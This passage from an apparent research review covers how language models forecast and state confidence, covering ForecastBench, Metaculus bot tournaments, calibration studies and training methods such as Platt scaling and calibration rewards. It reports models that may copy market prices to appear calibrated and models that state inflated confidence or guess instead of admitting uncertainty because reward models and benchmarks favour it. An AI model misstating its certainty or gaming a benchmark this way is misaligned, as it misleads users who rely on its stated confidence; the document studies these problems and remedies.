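so a forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came close.

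A model that repeats a well-calibrated market price will look well calibrated itself. For one of the top 30 entries on ForecastBench, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. A good forecaster would often agree with the market, so this doesn't prove copying, but it makes the benchmark's market questions a poor test of a model's own calibration.

### Metaculus's tournaments

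Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete on new questions. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, using a logarithmic score that can't be interpreted as a Brier score. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

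The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 in the summer tournament, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have also done well against the public. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the site's summer cup on 20 August 2026. Most of the leading systems are specialised and combine models with search and other tools. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

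In Metaculus's spring results, the bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) but ahead on numerical ones (+3.47), which is surprising because models usually give ranges that are too narrow. But there were only 21 numerical questions, so the difference could easily be luck.

### Do models overstate or hedge?

ForecastBench and Metaculus rank forecasters by total score, so a model could tie with superforecasters and still be more overconfident. The best evidence on calibration comes from smaller studies, and their results conflict.

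Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The events were settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no access to news. Nel instructed them to be calibrated and reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably much too high. The prompt asked for an answer and the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 on all but one question, although only about 40% of the events happened. If these numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in that answer.

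Nel's figures for average confidence avoid this problem because they count 20% and 80% as equally confident. Every model is still overconfident by this measure, but much less so.

| Model | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) | Numbers within 10 of either end | Share wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 19% | 21% |
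| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 16% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 35% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 38% | 32% |

Claude was about as overconfident as the Good Judgment Project's untrained forecasters who worked alone (4.3 points), and Kimi-K2 was about as overconfident as Tetlock's experts (12 points). However, the people answered different questions from the models and could read the news.

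Claude seems to have followed the instructions, so its numbers can be plotted as an ordinary calibration curve. It was overconfident at both ends. Events it gave less than a 10% chance (5% on average) happened 19% of the time. Events it gave a 90% or higher chance (95% on average) happened 70% of the time, though there were only 20 of them.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, also tested models without search, using 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For events after the training cutoff, they split Claude Opus's Brier score into its parts:

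0.215 (uncertainty) + 0.012 (calibration) − 0.034 (resolution) = 0.193

Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. The larger problem was resolution, the model's limited ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A calibration term of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

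Alur and colleagues found the opposite of overconfidence. They report that models hedge towards 50%, for instance by giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They suspect that this comes from training on human ratings, and they correct it with Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds:

new odds = b × (old odds)ᵃ

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or 84%. Values of *a* above 1 push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and values below 1 pull them towards the middle.

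Platt scaling also improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in early 2025, but the Metaculus review doesn't report which way it moved the forecasts. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), it slightly worsened the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news, from 0.152 to 0.154. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts averaged over seven model versions, whose calibration curves broadly followed the diagonal.

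The hard-easy effect may explain part of the disagreement. Nel's models had no news and got only about two thirds of their answers right, so we would expect overconfidence. Alur and colleagues' system could search, and its much better Brier score suggests the questions were easier for it, so we would expect more caution. Combining several forecasts may add to the caution. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving one model the same questions with and without news and comparing the calibration curves.

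### Leaning towards "yes", extreme forecasts and rounding

The evidence that models lean towards "yes" is weak. *Can AI outpredict humans?* reports that in Metaculus's tournament for the third quarter of 2024, the bots gave probabilities of 70% to 75% on the five questions where they did worst relative to the professionals, and none of the five events happened. But we can infer little about the other questions from the bots' worst five. On Nel's questions, Claude's average probability was 44% and about 40% of the events happened, a difference that could be due to chance.

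Prompts can also hide such a tendency. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. On a question about whether something will happen by a certain date, that usually means leaning towards "no".

A better test is to ask about an event and its opposite separately. If a model is biased towards "yes", the two probabilities will add up to more than 100% on average. Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster such pairs of questions and found a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points. Their main results don't show whether the totals were usually too high or too low. Some of the gap must be noise, because the system researched each question separately.

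How often a forecaster should give probabilities near 0% or 100% depends on the questions. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so extreme forecasts are often reasonable there. On Nel's questions, however, the models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time when they were more than 90% confident.

Many bot makers set a minimum and a maximum probability for their bots' forecasts. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners did this, and those who did tended to score higher. One probable reason is that bots sometimes treat an open question as settled, and a logarithmic score heavily penalizes a near-certain forecast that is wrong. Limits resemble the inward rounding that helped ordinary human forecasters but harmed superforecasters. A system can use both limits and Platt scaling, for example by moving 70% to 84% and capping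 forecasts at 97%.

None of these studies counts how often models round their forecasts. Metaculus's prompt asks for a probability in the form "ZZ%", which encourages whole numbers, and on other tasks models given a free choice of whole numbers mostly choose multiples of 5. A system's final forecasts can hide this rounding, because averaging several answers of 60% and 65%, or copying a market price of 36%, produces a fine-grained number even if the underlying model always rounds. Researchers would need to count the round numbers in each model's answers before the system combined or adjusted them.

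### Training on resolved outcomes

A model can learn from forecasting much as a person does, by making predictions and comparing them with what happened. Researchers usually take questions that have already resolved, ask the model for probabilities without showing it the outcomes, and adjust the model to improve its score. If they use the Brier score, the training directly rewards good calibration.

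The Metaculus review lists several models trained this way, including one by Turtel and colleagues (2025), and concludes that the method brings small open models close to the previous generation of leading models. Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions outside its training set, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211 without such training. Foresight's maker, Lightning Rod, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that a later version scored 67.7 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 69.3 for superforecasters. These are total scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from calibration.

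Yuan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to revise the GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities after reading its reasoning on several related questions. The training rewarded accuracy, logical consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The training questions had resolved before March 2026, and the test questions appeared from May to July. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

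The small model seems to have learned mostly which individual forecasts to change, so better calibration probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. A model can learn that forecasts are generally too high or too low without reading the written reasoning, yet without that reasoning the improvement was only 2.7%. Platt scaling, which corrects only that kind of error, had made the same forecasts slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues also calculated the small model's probabilities from the token probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of having it write numbers, which removes any preference for round numbers.

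The Good Judgment Project's human forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and years of scores barely improved their calibration. But people answer relatively few questions and have to wait for the results, while a model can train on thousands of resolved questions in one run, enough to correct even a small bias.

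## What training does to a model's confidence

Few language models learn from resolved questions as those forecasting models did. Most go through pre-training on text, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and developers don't normally reward them at any of these stages for stating an accurate probability. Pre-training does reward accurate token probabilities, but later training often makes those probabilities less accurate.

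### Why base models are well calibrated

In pre-training, the penalty on each token is the logarithmic score of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A forecaster minimises this score on average by stating the true frequency. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on a large group of questions, but the training text contains that answer only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as one, the average penalty is

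−0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the average penalty to 0.673, and no other probability gives a lower average. Training should therefore make this change, provided the model can recognise the questions in the group.

Early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence in its answer is the probability it gives to a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models were often well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated after pre-training but much less so after training on human feedback. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with the first observation of this decline.

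Longer answers are harder to assess because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

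Researchers ran more than 650 tests on models of very different sizes, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the same argument about easy reductions in the penalty, plus one condition. To lower its probability of a Paris-type answer, a model has to adjust its first token, so it must be able to predict its answer before it starts writing. That is plausible for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation. As expected, base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident, because the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right even when it had only a modest lead.

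The researchers also tested the condition directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. The Qwen base models whose answer distributions it predicted best were also the best calibrated.

A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on how often a base model makes false statements. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, even when everything in the text is true. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly.

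### The same models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whose experiment on ownership bias appeared earlier, also compared the base and post-trained versions of their six open models. They tested the post-trained versions with a plain prompt and in the usual chat format. The table gives the six models' average expected calibration error on MMLU.

| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
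|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training more than tripled the error of the letter probabilities, although it also raised accuracy by almost 5 points. The chat format added little error, so most of the increase came from the training.

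The base models' stated percentages were already poor, however. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the number a writer would give, not for giving an accurate one. (The errors in the last three rows are large partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, and three of every four were wrong. A model that stated 64% every time would have an error of 0.39.)

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find out which training step harms calibration. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version finetuned on example replies, a step that uses the same logarithmic penalty as pre-training. A third version, which had also gone through preference tuning, was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, not by the confidence the model stated.

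Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied the confidence that models stated on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' answers covered a fair range of the scale before training on human preferences, but nearly all were at the top afterwards.

The effect on calibration was less clear. The paper reports that calibration got worse, but its results for Llama3-8B show a lower calibration error after reinforcement learning in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and the figures imply that average confidence stayed at about 99%. The whole improvement came from accuracy, as it did with the undergraduates Oskamp taught rules for reading profiles.

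### Why preference tuning raises confidence

Developers who use human feedback usually first train a separate model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of replies. The reward model then scores each reply, and that score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Leng and colleagues took pairs of replies that people had already ranked and added a random confidence score to each. When they gave reward models the same reply with a confidence of 7 to 10 and with a confidence of 0 to 3, the models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for replies that people had rejected. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can therefore increase its reward by stating high confidence, whatever the quality of its answer.

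More recent work finds that the bias also applies to confidence expressed in words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested significantly preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Their accuracy at recognising right answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

Reward models may have learned their bias against expressed uncertainty from people. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human ratings that developers use in post-training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. That preference is reasonable in a single comparison, since a rater who can check an answer has no use for "I'm not sure" in front of a correct one. But a reward model trained on many such choices can learn to penalize doubt in general.

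The same researchers tested nine chatbots from 2023. When the prompt didn't ask about certainty, only about 5% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" or "maybe". When the chatbots did express certainty, they were wrong 47% of the time. In a separate experiment, people relied on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

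Preference tuning can also raise token probabilities without any bias against hedging. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that matched their preferences would favour A by 60 to 40. But a training pair usually records only one verdict, and the training penalty keeps falling as the model favours the winner more strongly, so the model can end up favouring A by 95 to 5. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

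Finetuning four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers repaired their calibration. Expected calibration error on new questions of the same kind fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose slightly. This finetuning used the same logarithmic penalty as pre-training, so the result fits the explanation that this penalty makes base models calibrated. Training for low calibration error alone pushed the model towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error but 25% accuracy.

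Xiao and colleagues picked the four models for their poor calibration, so the damage in these models is greater than is typical. They left out Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was already decently calibrated.

Leng and colleagues instead changed the reward for stated confidence. One of their methods needs no answer key. It removes the stated number from a reply, lets the reward model score what is left, and then adjusts the score:

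new reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to a reply's reward if the reply scores 1 point above the recent average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 0.05 with this reward adjustment, compared with 0.17 under ordinary reinforcement learning. AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.58, so the model had learned to state lower confidence but had not become better at identifying its wrong answers.

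### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame another part of the overconfidence on how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and zero from declining, so it should guess even if *p* is 1%. If a wrong answer instead costs *w* points, the expected score from guessing is

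p − (1 − p) × w

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *w* points, a guess with probability *p* of being correct has a positive expected score only if *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

Most benchmarks don't penalise a wrong answer more than answering "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, and developers who optimise for benchmarks will favour the guesser. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark makers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for made-up facts would not outweigh all the others. They note that students bluff on exams for the same reason, but that people also learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be valuable.

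This explains why a model guesses, but not why it writes "95%" beside the guess, since the number doesn't affect the score. Rewarding only right answers may affect calibration indirectly, though. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes it as a known cause of worse calibration and more made-up answers, and proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the model's other attempts at the question and for wrong answers that disagree with them. The aim is for repeated answers to agree mainly when they are right, so that nobody needs to ask the model for a number.

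### Rewarding accurate numbers

Developers can also make the reward depend on the stated number. Damani and colleagues proposed the best-known version, in which a model writes an answer and a confidence *c*, and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part rewards accuracy and the second subtracts the squared error from the Brier score. For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

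p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only if the model states its true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right. A reward for correctness alone gives it 0.10 on average, whatever confidence it states. The combined reward averages 0.01 if it states 10% and −0.71 if it states 95%. The forecasting models in the previous section learned from similar rewards.

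In practice this works less well than the formula suggests. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to the confidence levels that models state before this training begins. They had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer a large set of mathematics problems, and collected ten answers to each problem. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

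Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually tries. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards any particular number is

(probability of stating it) × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

A hypothetical model is right 60% of the time and can state only 60% or 95% confidence. It scores 0.12 higher on average when it states 60%. If it already states 60% half the time, training pushes it towards that answer with a strength of about 0.031. If it states 60% only 2% of the time, the push is about 0.0024, or 13 times weaker. The model therefore learns more slowly in the second case, even though it has more to learn. The experiments used a more complicated update rule, so this calculation shows why the problem is likely but not how large it is.

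Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward. The model's average calibration improved, but it still used few distinct confidence values. Accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier mathematics test and a harder one, while mean confidence fell by only 9.7%, so the hard-easy effect remained after training that explicitly rewarded calibration.

### Teaching low numbers first

The remedy in the same paper, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised finetuning before the reinforcement learning. It has three parts:

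1. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong.
2. The researchers draw equal numbers of answers for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
3. The model learns the target confidence for every answer, but learns the reasoning only from right answers, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

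If a model solves a problem 30 times out of 50, for example, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the true success rate.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions like those in training and eight sets of more general questions. The first row shows the released model, which had already been through post-training.

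| Further training | Maths: share right | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: share right | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Damani's reward | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

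Rewarding only right answers made calibration slightly better on mathematics, where accuracy improved, and worse on general questions, where accuracy didn't improve. Damani's reward improved calibration much more, and starting from CalibSFT improved it further. The combination also improved discrimination, unlike the remedies that only lower a model's stated confidence. CalibSFT had a similar benefit with the four other confidence-training methods in the study.

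The models also got better at adjusting their confidence to difficulty. With Damani's reward alone, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight mathematics sets was 0.77, and CalibSFT raised it to 0.96. On the general sets it rose from 0.51 to 0.73. The error on general questions was still large, at 0.18, which means that much of what the model learned about its confidence in mathematics didn't transfer. Learning also transferred poorly in the early training experiments with people.

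How a model is asked for its confidence also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list the possible answers and give probabilities that added up to 100%, with "None of the above" for anything missing. Three small models trained with Damani's reward were better calibrated this way than when they gave one answer and one number. For Qwen3-4B, the calibration error was 0.18 compared with 0.32 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.09 compared with 0.25 on open questions. The reward was essentially the same in both cases, so it apparently wasn't enough to teach the models the better way of reasoning. Haran's human participants improved similarly when they had to give a probability for every interval in the range of possible values.

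### Information that the stated number leaves out

Training can improve stated confidence quickly only if the model already has some information about which answers are right. Several recent studies suggest that models do have this information.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* examined Gemma 3 4B, which stated close to maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The researcher then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal activity, and the classifier's AUROC reached 0.84. The internal activity therefore contains information about whether an answer is right, though a classifier trained on an answer key may pick up patterns that the model never uses.

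Finetuning can bring some of that information into the stated number. The first attempt failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the target numbers were high. When the researcher put those questions back, AUROC rose to 0.77. Finetuning on randomly shuffled targets didn't help, so the gain came from matching the targets to the right questions. Like CalibSFT, this result suggests that a model needs training examples with low confidence. But the model's new numbers were almost all 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57% to 50%.

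Models use some of their internal information when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers measured how the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% of the time at the strongest high-confidence setting. The intervention changed behaviour mostly by moving probability between declining and the real answers.

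The same study shows that a model's confidence can be far too extreme and still rank answers well. Calibrating GPT-4o's token probabilities required dividing its raw scores by 4.1, which turns 99% into about 75% when there are two options. This correction can't change AUROC, which measures the ranking and was already 0.90. Further tests suggested that neither the token probabilities nor the stated confidence captured all the information about certainty in the model's internal activity.

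It is less clear why the stated number leaves so much out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence along perpendicular directions in their internal activity. If so, training could raise stated confidence without changing the information about accuracy.

Models' verbal hedges also reflect their uncertainty poorly. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) measured how well the confidence expressed in three models' answers matched how consistently the models gave those answers. On their scale, 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

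Finetuning a model on answers hedged according to how often they agreed with its other samples, such as "likely" for 60% agreement, raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. This method needs no answer key, but it teaches the model to report its consistency rather than its accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to call that answer certain.

### Did the overconfidence come from human text?

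Xiong and colleagues suggested that models state high confidence because they imitate how people talk. If so, people blame post-training too much for overconfidence. The best evidence for this view is that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average error of 0.39 in the percentages that base models stated, already about two thirds of the 0.61 they found after post-training.

But a base model's poor probabilities don't necessarily come from human overconfidence. The model may handle requests for a percentage badly because few texts contain a question, an answer and an accurate probability. Human overconfidence alone also doesn't easily explain why base models differ so much. In the same tests, the larger Llama base model had an error of 0.17 and the larger Gemma base model had one of 0.52, even though both probably learned from broadly similar collections of human writing.

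The case that post-training harms calibration is stronger for token probabilities than for stated confidence. Token probabilities start out well calibrated and get worse after post-training, and at least two mechanisms could cause this. With stated confidence, post-training seems to worsen an existing problem. Leng and colleagues' reward models provide a plausible reason, but the before-and-after results in the same study are mixed.

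Raters who dislike hedging could also teach a model to sound too sure, even if everyone who wrote its training text were perfectly calibrated. The model would be learning the raters' preferences rather than copying anyone's overconfidence.
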